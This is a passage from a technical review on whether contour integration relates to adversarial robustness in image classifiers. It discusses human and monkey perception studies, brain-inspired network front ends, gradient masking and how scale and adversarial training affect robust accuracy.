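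Later results from the same line of research suggest that extra viewing time may not remove the effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, again at 32/255. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the same perturbation flipped upside down. This 4.6-point gap is within the 4 to 9 points they estimated for brief viewing. They caution that such a large perturbation may have hidden useful parts of the picture, so the gap may not mean that people saw the wrong animal.

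Their main experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and a more sensitive test. People saw two copies of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different category, and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat, with no time limit. The photograph might show an omelette, so neither answer was obviously right. At 2/255, people's choices matched the networks' on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The choices of a network that was not used to compute the perturbations matched on 85.3%. The human effect was statistically reliable, with almost 400 participants, but it was a slight bias in an unusual comparison. People still made relatively few errors when they classified single images, even at 16/255.

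*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts more doubt on the similarity between people and networks. Their agreement varied greatly from person to person and from image to image, and it fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour.

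Observers that rely on contours, including people, may still be open to attacks that alter them. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a transformer influenced people more than those computed on a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained stronger edges, and people tended to choose the image whose perturbation had more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

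### How sensitive are neurons in a monkey's brain?

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, and fitted a network to the recordings. They then computed perturbations against that network, showed the monkey the perturbed images and used the new responses to improve the fit. They repeated this over six days.

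For a site with response r, they measured the largest change an attack produced, averaged over images and divided by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary images:

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|\right]$$

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Some of the effects were large. For example, perturbations with a Euclidean length of 10 made pictures from a site's least preferred categories produce 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from its most preferred categories. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, would change each value by about 6.6/255.

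The IT sites may be even more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had to attack them through an imperfect model, whereas they had exact gradients for the artificial networks. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

However, these results do not show that a monkey is as easy to fool as an adversarially trained network. Each attack targeted one recording site, but a monkey's decision presumably draws on many cells. A change in one may not affect the rest. The experiment does weaken the idea that the brain contains representations far more robust than any engineers have built.

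### A contour-integration layer inside AlexNet

Khan and colleagues based their layer on the lateral connections in V1. It takes the response of each edge-detecting unit and adds an adjustment. To compute the adjustment, the layer multiplies the unit's response by a weighted sum of the responses around it, adds a constant and applies an activation function:

$$A' = A + \sigma\left(A \sum_j W_j A_j + b\right)$$

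Suppose a unit has a response of 2 and the constant is zero. If its neighbours have detected edges that line up with its own, the weighted sum might be 0.5, which would raise the response to 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Edges at the wrong angles might make the sum negative and lower the response. If the unit has detected nothing, the product is zero regardless of its neighbours' responses. Kapadia and colleagues found the same pattern in monkey V1.

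Each kernel covers a neighbourhood of 35 by 35 positions, much larger than the 11-by-11 filters that detect the edges. The researchers trained each kernel on 30,000 displays of Gabor patches, some with a path running through the centre. The target was how much a similar path strengthens the response of a monkey's V1 cell. They had no monkey recordings for curved paths, so they scaled the target by how well people detect those paths.

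Much as intended, the trained layer strengthened responses more for longer paths and less for paths that curved sharply or had wide gaps. It also picked out a circle, although its training displays contained no circles. Most work on brain-inspired defences lacks such direct evidence of grouping.

The researchers then placed the contour layer after AlexNet's first layer, fixed the weights of both and retrained the rest of the network on ImageNet. The contour layer changed only 22 of the 96 channels, because the other filters either did not detect edges or responded to patterns too fine for the training displays.

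Later layers could therefore still use texture from the other 74 channels. In the linear example, adding a contour to a texture protected the classifier much less than replacing the texture did. Khan and colleagues did not report whether the complete network's classifications depended on the strengthened contours, so the test shows grouping only within the layer.

### Why the attack results cannot establish an effect

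The attack changed one, three or five pixels by any amount. It used differential evolution, which starts with a random collection of possible changes and repeatedly combines and selects the most damaging ones. It needs the network's class probabilities but not its gradients. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three trials of 300 correctly classified images, and the spread across trials:

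| Pixels changed | AlexNet | AlexNet with contour layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% ± 0.4 | 8.22% ± 1.8 |
| 3 | 10.6% ± 2.2 | 9.76% ± 2.0 |
| 5 | 10.4% ± 2.1 | 9.55% ± 1.75 |

The difference for one pixel amounts to about one image in 300, and for three or five pixels to between two and three images. With 900 images per network and a success rate near 10%, chance in the choice of images alone gives the difference a standard error of about

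$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{900}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% interval for the five-pixel result therefore runs from a 3.6-point benefit to a 1.9-point harm. All three comparisons favour the contour layer, but they involve the same pair of networks, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The paper also describes three samples of images, not three training runs. Two ordinary AlexNets trained from different starting weights might differ by just as much.

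Reliably detecting a difference of 0.84 points would take about 20,000 correctly classified images per network. These networks classified only 36% to 38% of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set correctly, so even the whole set would provide slightly too few.

The attack also seems to have missed many successful perturbations. A five-pixel attack can leave two pixels unchanged, so the best one must succeed at least as often as the best three-pixel attack. But the five-pixel attack tested succeeded slightly less often than the three-pixel attack against both networks. The method's developers had reported a one-pixel success rate of 41.22% on AlexNet, about five times the rate Khan and colleagues found. Khan and colleagues point to their different image processing and shorter training, and say that the search needs tuning for the range of input values.

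Even a well-tuned attack of this kind would be a narrow test. A few isolated pixels do not form a contour, so a layer that favours aligned edges may well ignore them. PGD can instead make a small, coordinated change to every fragment of an outline. Suppose a unit and its aligned neighbours all have a response of 1, and the weighted sum is 2, so that the layer's output is 3. If an attacker weakens all of these responses by 10%, the output becomes

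$$0.9 + 0.9 \times (2 \times 0.9) = 2.52$$

a drop of 16%. The layer has magnified the attack because it multiplies one weakened response by others. Contour integration could therefore help against a few-pixel attack and do harm against PGD. Khan and colleagues call their results preliminary and list tests with other attacks as future work.

### A simulated V1 and the role of noise

VOneNet copies V1 more closely in other respects but leaves out contour integration. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, began by comparing 30 networks with recordings from monkey V1. Networks that better predicted the recordings had higher robust accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers then replaced the first part of several networks with a fixed model of V1, which works in three stages:

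1. Gabor filters detect stripes and edges at many angles and sizes, in proportions taken from recordings.
2. Half the channels imitate simple cells, which respond to a particular arrangement of light and dark. The rest imitate complex cells, which respond to an edge whichever side is lighter.
3. Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its average response, as in real neurons.

The table compares ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The attack column averages results over PGD attacks with small budgets (at most 1/255 for attacks with a per-pixel limit).

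| | Clean images | PGD attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet almost matched adversarial training against these attacks and lost much less accuracy on clean images. Noise makes gradient masking a particular risk, because an attack may follow a random change in the gradient. To reduce this risk, the researchers averaged ten gradient samples at every step. They also confirmed that larger attack budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero.

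They also removed parts of the V1 model one at a time and retrained the network. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Part removed | PGD attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

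Without noise, VOneNet's robust accuracy was only about four points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. But adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's combined improvement on attacks and corruptions. The V1 filters and the noise evidently work better together than either does alone.

When Dapello and colleagues trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off for the attack and the test, more than half of the gain in robust accuracy remained. The noise therefore does more than disrupt the attack. Training with it must have led the later layers to use features that small changes disturb less.

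The size of the noise suggests why this protection is limited. An average V1 response in the model is 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57. A perturbation that raises the response to 0.35 shifts it by only about 1/22 of that standard deviation, which is too little to detect in a single unit. But when a later layer adds up n units that an attacker has pushed in the same direction, the total shift grows in proportion to n, while independent noise grows only with √n. The shift matches the noise at about 480 units and exceeds it beyond that. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) likewise reports that noise makes a network's responses to clean and attacked images overlap, but somewhat reduces clean accuracy.

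*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) tested the V1 model on CIFAR10 with a small convolutional network, at the more usual budget of 8/255. It also tested a wavelet transform, a set of fixed filters at several scales that comes from mathematics and physics instead of brain recordings.

| First stage | Noise | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Modelled on neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% |
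| V1 model | None | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets | Equal for all units | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4% | 0.04% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% |

The V1 model kept some robustness, but much less than adversarial training provided. The wavelets, which do not imitate V1, did better. Su and Kempe used small images and a simple network rather than the original ImageNet set-up, so their result does not establish VOneNet's accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255. But it shows that the near-tie with adversarial training may not hold at larger perturbation budgets.

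The noisy V1 model scored 27.6% under AutoAttack but 9.5% under PGD, even though AutoAttack should be at least as strong. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) suggests why such AutoAttack scores can be too high. AutoAttack's methods usually stop at the network's first error, but a noisy network may make that error by chance and answer correctly the next time. The PGD score is therefore the better estimate, and an attack that averaged more gradients might lower it further.

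None of these experiments measured grouping. Each Gabor filter in VOneNet works independently of its neighbours. Dapello and colleagues mention contextual modulation, in which surrounding edges influence a cell's response, only as a possible addition.

### Uneven sampling and multiple scales

The retina samples the centre of gaze much more finely than the edges of the scene. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) imitated this by resampling each image around a fixation point, with fewer samples further away. The network averaged its scores over five fixation points. A second design imitated the range of receptive field sizes in V1. It cut out four squares around each fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resized them all to 40 pixels and processed each in a separate branch.

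At attack budgets up to about 5/255, these designs raised accuracy under attack by as much as 30 percentage points over the better of two baselines. One baseline averaged its scores over ordinary crops, so processing several parts of the image cannot explain the gain. The designs gave no significant benefit at larger budgets. On CIFAR10, both did worse than adversarial training.

The small-budget gains seem genuine. The attacks used the full gradient through the sampling step. PGD did at least as much damage as a single-step attack, and running it for up to 1,000 steps made little further difference. Attacks transferred from a standard ResNet did far less damage, which is also evidence against gradient masking.

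Vuyyuru and colleagues tested simpler versions to find the source of the gains. Shrinking and enlarging the image evenly made the network less robust, so the benefit of the retinal design seems to come from its uneven sampling. They speculate that this encourages the network to learn larger features. In the second design, using only the largest square gave part of the benefit, and combining scales gave more. However, larger features are not necessarily joined contours, and they did not test grouping.

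*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a much stronger claim for a related idea. The method stacks copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise and small shifts inspired by eye movements. It also combines predictions from several layers, because an attack that changes the network's final prediction may leave the predictions from earlier layers correct.

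If the layers' scores were simply averaged, an attacker could change the result by manipulating a single layer. Suppose five layers each give "dog" a score of 2 and "car" a score of 0. Raising one layer's score for "car" to 15 makes the average for "car" 3, which beats dog's 2, but the median for "car" is still 0. The paper's method, CrossMax, adjusts the scores so that no layer or category dominates, then uses the median or another ranked score, such as the third highest.

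They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, at 8/255 and without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the released code in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found severe gradient masking, and their attacks cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The method has no step that links contour fragments, so neither set of results is evidence about whether grouping improves robustness.

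### Recurrent and feedback networks

Networks with lateral or top-down connections offer a closer test of the hypothesis. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which lateral recurrence and two-way connections between layers improved adversarial robustness, but they give no figures or attack budgets, so it is unclear whether the gains would survive a strong attack.

Recurrence alone does not seem to make a network robust. Dapello and colleagues also attacked CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. Their stronger attacks, which changed each pixel by at most 1/255 when the limit was per pixel, reduced its accuracy almost to chance, as they did for ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Replacing its first part with the V1 model made it more robust. The failure of CORnet-S is evidence against recurrence as a general defence, but not against contour integration, because the researchers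 did not measure how well the network grouped contours.

The horizontal gated recurrent unit would be a better test because it learns to trace paths. Researchers could vary the number of rounds in which its units exchange signals, much as Elsayed and colleagues limited how long people saw an image. If linking fragments protects the network, its accuracy under attack should rise as extra rounds let it link longer paths. The attack would have to backpropagate through every round.

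### The missing controlled experiment

Khan and colleagues' layer is a good starting point for a proper test because it keeps the lateral connections separate from the rest of the network. Researchers could train four versions of the same classifier:

- **Aligned:** the layer strengthens edges that continue one another, as in the original design, but in every channel that detects edges.
- **Ladder:** the layer has the same number and strength of connections, but turned at right angles, as in the ladder test.
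- **Aligned, contours only:** later layers receive the strengthened edge channels and nothing else.
- **Ladder, contours only:** later layers receive the edge channels from the ladder layer and nothing else.

Comparing the aligned and ladder versions would separate the effect of grouping from the effects of extra weights and larger receptive fields. Both versions should strengthen signals by the same average amount on ordinary photographs, because real edges tend to line up and would otherwise produce stronger signals in the aligned version. The two contours-only versions would test whether grouping helps only when it replaces texture. None of the networks should contain noise, which could hide a small effect or be mistaken for one.

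The versions would need similar accuracy on clean images and several training runs each. The researchers should first confirm that the aligned networks detect contours better in paired displays and that their object classifications depend on contours. They should then run PGD through the contour layer with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, along with a gradient-free attack. If robust accuracy were around 30%, detecting a two-percentage-point difference between two networks would take about 8,000 images per network, or possibly fewer if both were tested on the same images.

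Finally, they could switch off the lateral connections in the trained networks and repeat the attacks. Accuracy would probably fall somewhat in any version, because the later layers would have learned to expect signals adjusted by those connections. If robust accuracy fell more in the aligned networks than in the ladder networks, with no such difference on clean images, that would be good evidence that linking contours had been protecting the aligned networks.

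## Do larger models and larger datasets improve both contour integration and robustness?

Larger models and models trained on larger datasets recognize broken outlines better and have a higher shape bias. More accurate networks also take somewhat larger perturbations to fool. But without adversarial training, nearly all networks still fail under strong attacks.

Scale provides a natural test of whether weak contour integration makes networks fragile. Networks trained on billions of photographs recognise fragmented objects far better than other networks, even though the photographs were not collected to improve contour integration. If weak contour integration were the main reason networks are easy to fool, these networks should also resist adversarial attacks much better without any special training. Finding that they don't would be strong evidence against this explanation, while finding that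 they do would support it only slightly, because a larger training set changes much else about a network.

### Shape bias in very large models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The training sets ranged from about one million to one billion images. More data improved accuracy on the altered images more than any change of architecture, and the best transformer, trained on 14 million images, beat the human average. Transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks, though no network's shape bias matched that of people.

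CLIP behaved much like people, and this advantage seemed to require both its transformer and its training on captions. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs relabeled by CLIP, but this did not make it more robust to the alterations. A ResNet-50 given CLIP's own training on images and captions did very badly. The number of images alone therefore cannot explain a trend across networks of different sizes.

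Two years later, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) described ViT-22B, a transformer trained on about four billion images. One version had a shape bias of 87%, much closer to the human level of 96% than the 20% to 30% of most earlier networks. ViT-22B also correctly classified 83.7% of the images in ImageNet-C, which are corrupted but not adversarial, compared with 70.1% for a much smaller transformer.

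Models smaller than ViT-22B and trained on less data have also reached human-level shape bias. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. These models generate images from text. To use one as a classifier, researchers check which label's description best accounts for the image. Imagen's score is above the human average, but this isn't evidence that it joins fragments better than people do.

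Large datasets raised both shape bias and tolerance of random image damage, but adversarial training raises shape bias while reducing that tolerance. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and four with adversarial training at Euclidean budgets up to 5. Shape bias rose with every increase in the budget, but the networks got worse at handling random damage, and rotating the photographs by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. A high shape bias is therefore a poor guide to either kind of robustness unless one knows how the network acquired it.

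### How large a change it takes to fool a more accurate network

The broadest study of attacks on ordinary networks gives more encouraging results about scale. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks, only a few of them adversarially trained, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they used PGD to search for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that changed the network's answer. They call the average of these lengths the network's perturbation tolerance.

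Tolerance rose with ImageNet accuracy (rank correlation 0.70). The most accurate network, a very large transformer called EVA, got 89.6% of ImageNet right, about 22 points more than adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and rivalled their tolerance. Taken at face value, this means that work on ordinary accuracy has also produced a fair amount of robustness.

This evidence deserves somewhat less weight because each attack took only three steps. Every attack eventually succeeded, so no network's gradients were completely masked. But a longer search would probably have found shorter perturbations, and it might have shortened them more for some networks than for others.

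Image size is another problem, because each network received pictures at its own preferred resolution. If an attacker changes every colour value in an image w pixels wide by 1/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\frac{\sqrt{3w^2}}{255} = \frac{w\sqrt{3}}{255}$$

This is 1.52 for an image 224 pixels wide and 2.28 for one 336 pixels wide, which is EVA's input size. EVA could therefore appear 50% more tolerant than a smaller network even when the change to each pixel was the same. Linsley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel, which avoids this bias, and found a correlation of 0.72. Resolution therefore does not explain the trend, though it may make individual networks appear more tolerant than they are.

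The distances are also hard to convert into the budgets that other studies use. The search had a stated upper limit of 10, yet the average distance for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 23.95, so the two numbers cannot be on the same scale.

The researchers then examined where on the image the attacks landed. For each network, they correlated the perturbations with ClickMe maps, in which people had marked the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The match got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.53). The average correlation between map and perturbation was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, and −0.15 for EVA, which means that attacks on EVA tended to fall on parts that people consider unimportant.

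This counts against the idea that larger networks resist attack because they have come to recognise objects as people do. It is weaker evidence about contours, because a map marks a region, not a kind of feature. An animal's face contains fur as well as an outline, so an attack on either would count as a match.

A different intervention improved both measures without a larger dataset. The neural harmonizer adds a second goal to ordinary training: the network's gradient map, g, should resemble the human map, φ. In simplified form, the loss is

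$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\| P_i(g) - P_i(\varphi) \right\|$$

where Pᵢ shrinks both maps to a coarser scale and λ sets how much the resemblance counts. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a tolerance of 14.69, so it was still well short of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but it was 14 points more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on it concentrated on features such as a monkey's face. Teaching a network where to look can evidently make it harder to fool. The experiment did not test whether the network had learned to group anything.

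### Why greater tolerance has not produced high robust accuracy

Perturbation tolerance and robust accuracy can give very different impressions of the same network. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image x, or zero if the network is already wrong. Then

$$\text{average tolerance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i) \qquad \text{robust accuracy at } \epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i) > \epsilon\right]$$

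Suppose r is 0.5/255 for every image in a small network and 2/255 for every image in a large one. The large network tolerates perturbations four times as large, but both networks have zero robust accuracy at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy. This left too little difference between networks to study, so the researchers used a weaker attack for their comparison.

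AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which needs no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that this mixture makes gradient masking unlikely to inflate a score. *Beyond Accuracy* cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Those complaints affect how realistic the attack is, but they don't explain why it still fools a network that should have become hard to fool by learning to use outlines.

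The word "nearly" allows for exceptions, which might include a few networks trained on billions of images. If scale improves robustness only against perturbations well below 4/255, that benefit would still be real, but much smaller than the change in outline recognition would suggest.

### Training data and model size

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Despite the title, its six "attacks" are mostly visible image damage, closer to common corruptions than to adversarial perturbation. They consist of random colour changes, two kinds of translucent geometric mask, alterations involving added objects, the corruptions in ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. None of them uses a network's gradients or limits the size of the change,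 and the researchers leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

For this broader kind of damage, scale helped. The researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that a network got wrong after the alteration, and fitted it first to the number of training images and then to the number of images and parameters together:

$$\text{failures (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images})$$

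$$\text{failures (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Going from 1.2 million to 5 billion images cuts failures by about 11 percentage points under the first formula, but by less than 2 under the second, which holds model size constant. Most of the apparent benefit of data arose because networks trained on more data also tend to be larger. How much of the benefit belongs to each factor is uncertain, since there are only 36 networks and model size and dataset size have a correlation of 0.59, but it is hard to conclude from these numbers that dataset size matters more.

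Performance on fragmented outlines showed the opposite pattern, with dataset size predicting it far better than computation per image. If better grouping made networks tolerate damage, we would expect the same kind of scale to improve both. This is only weak evidence against a common cause, because parameter count is not the same as computation and the two studies tested different networks.

The kind of data also mattered. DINOv2-G failed on only 10.3% of images after training on 142 million carefully selected photographs. SigLIP networks came close to that failure rate but were trained on roughly 155 times as much data. DINOv2 and SigLIP also did well on the visual anagrams, which test the arrangement of parts, so tolerance of visible damage may be correlated with use of arrangement, though two families of network are too few to tell.

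The masks come closest to testing contour grouping, because they interrupt an object's outline but leave it partly visible. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even when the mask was about half opaque. At that opacity, the best networks missed about 13% of the images that people recognised. People may have been linking the visible pieces, or they may have been better at ignoring a repetitive pattern.

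### Transformers, convolutional networks and the current records

A transformer can link distant patches in a single layer, so if access to long-range structure protected a network, transformers should be harder to fool. Linsley and colleagues found that fooling transformers did take significantly larger perturbations than fooling convolutional networks. But the transformers in their comparison also differed in size, training data and training method.

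The advantage mostly disappears when the networks are trained similarly. The figures below come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested publicly available, adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The ViT-S and the two ConvNeXts come from a single study, and all three begin with a few convolutional layers.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
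|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Transformer | 23 | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 29 | 73.4% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 50 | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 26 | 74.5% | 43.1% |
| XCiT-M12 | Transformer | 46 | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 104 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Swin-B, 2022 training | Transformer | 88 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, 2024 training | Transformer | 88 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

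ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T have the same clean accuracy and differ by six images in a thousand under attack, a difference easily explained by chance. Larger networks within a family do better, and quadrupling the size of XCiT added 6.5 points to its score. But better training added 14.3 points to Swin-B's score with the same architecture and number of parameters.

Earlier papers show how sensitive these scores are to the training procedure. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) raised a ViT-B from 28.8% to 34.6% under AutoAttack by changing how it was trained, and claimed a record of 38.6% for its Swin-B. A bigger network does not become more robust if the attacks used in training are too weak for it. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) got only 43.8% from its largest network, XCiT-L12, until it used a two-step attack in training, which raised the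 score to 47.6%.

The side effects of adversarial training can depend on architecture. *RobustART* (2021) found that very mild training, with a budget of 0.5/255, improved transformers' accuracy on clean images but reduced convolutional networks' accuracy. So a comparison that trains both types with the same recipe may favour one of them.

Robustness records have risen considerably since 2022. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, lists 30 robust networks for ImageNet. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranges from 26% to 64%, excluding ShapePuri's unconfirmed claim of over 80%. Their clean accuracy ranges from 50% to 84%. Twenty-nine of the 30 used no additional training data.

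Networks with tens of millions of parameters and about 1.3 million training photographs can withstand attacks that defeat nearly all networks without adversarial training. Scale adds to the benefit of that training. Zimmerli and colleagues describe experiments on CIFAR10 in which robust accuracy grew with network size and the amount of synthetic data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. Current evidence suggests that a large training set helps most against attacks when the training includes them.

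### Multimodal systems

GPT-4o, which takes both pictures and text, came very close to people on fragmented outlines. Systems of this kind have a stronger shape bias than most image classifiers, but it is still much weaker than people's. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found values between 52.9% and 73.8% when the systems answered questions about cue-conflict images. Most scored higher than the CLIP transformer that many of them use to process images, which has a shape bias of about 60%. The language component can therefore change how much a system relies on shape rather than texture, even if the image features stay much the same.

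There is less evidence about damage to the images. Zimmerli and colleagues included PaliGemma, a multimodal system, in their tests, but they discarded its text output and fitted a simple classifier to its image features. They also used only the visible kind of alteration described above. Their results therefore do not show how a complete system would respond to a perturbation computed to fool it.

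GPT-4o is a poor subject for such a test because OpenAI has not released its weights. Outsiders would have to rely on black-box attacks, which can miss perturbations that an attack using the weights would find. Open multimodal systems would be better subjects if someone first measured how well they recognise fragmented outlines.

### Do the three measures rise together?

No network in these studies has all three measures (shape bias, score on fragmented outlines and robust accuracy) from the same trained copy. The table combines the available figures, with a dash where these studies give none.

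| Network | Shape bias | Fragmented outlines | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 22% | 31% (average for ResNets) | 16% at up to 1/255 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 70% | – | 52% at up to 1/255 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | Raised | Integration bias half of people's | At most 7.7% at 10/255 |
| ResNet-18, fragmented photographs | Higher still | Improved | – |
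| XCiT-S12, adversarial training | 47% of answers match shape | – | 43% at 4/255 |
| Best ConvNeXt on outlines | – | 55% | – |
| EVA | – | – | Similar tolerance to robust ResNet-50s |
| ViT-22B | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | Near human | – |

The outline percentages are the overall decoder-fit scores from *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, where people averaged 59%. The ResNet-50 rows combine different training runs, and the attacks differ in strength, so the last column is not a ranking.

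In networks with ordinary training, shape bias, outline recognition and robust accuracy all tend to improve with scale, though by different amounts. Shape bias has risen from about a quarter to nearly the human level, and outline recognition has reached the human level in at least one system, but robust accuracy at 4/255 has mostly stayed close to zero. Adversarial training raises shape bias and robust accuracy in networks with small training sets. The most important gap in the table is whether it also improves outline recognition.

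Almost every network scores near zero under attack, which could hide a weaker relationship between contour integration and robustness. A better test would find the smallest successful perturbation for each network that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested on fragmented objects, using a long attack, a limit on the change to each pixel and images of a single size. It should then compare networks with similar clean accuracy and training data, because either factor could raise both tolerance to perturbations and outline recognition, even if the two are unrelated.
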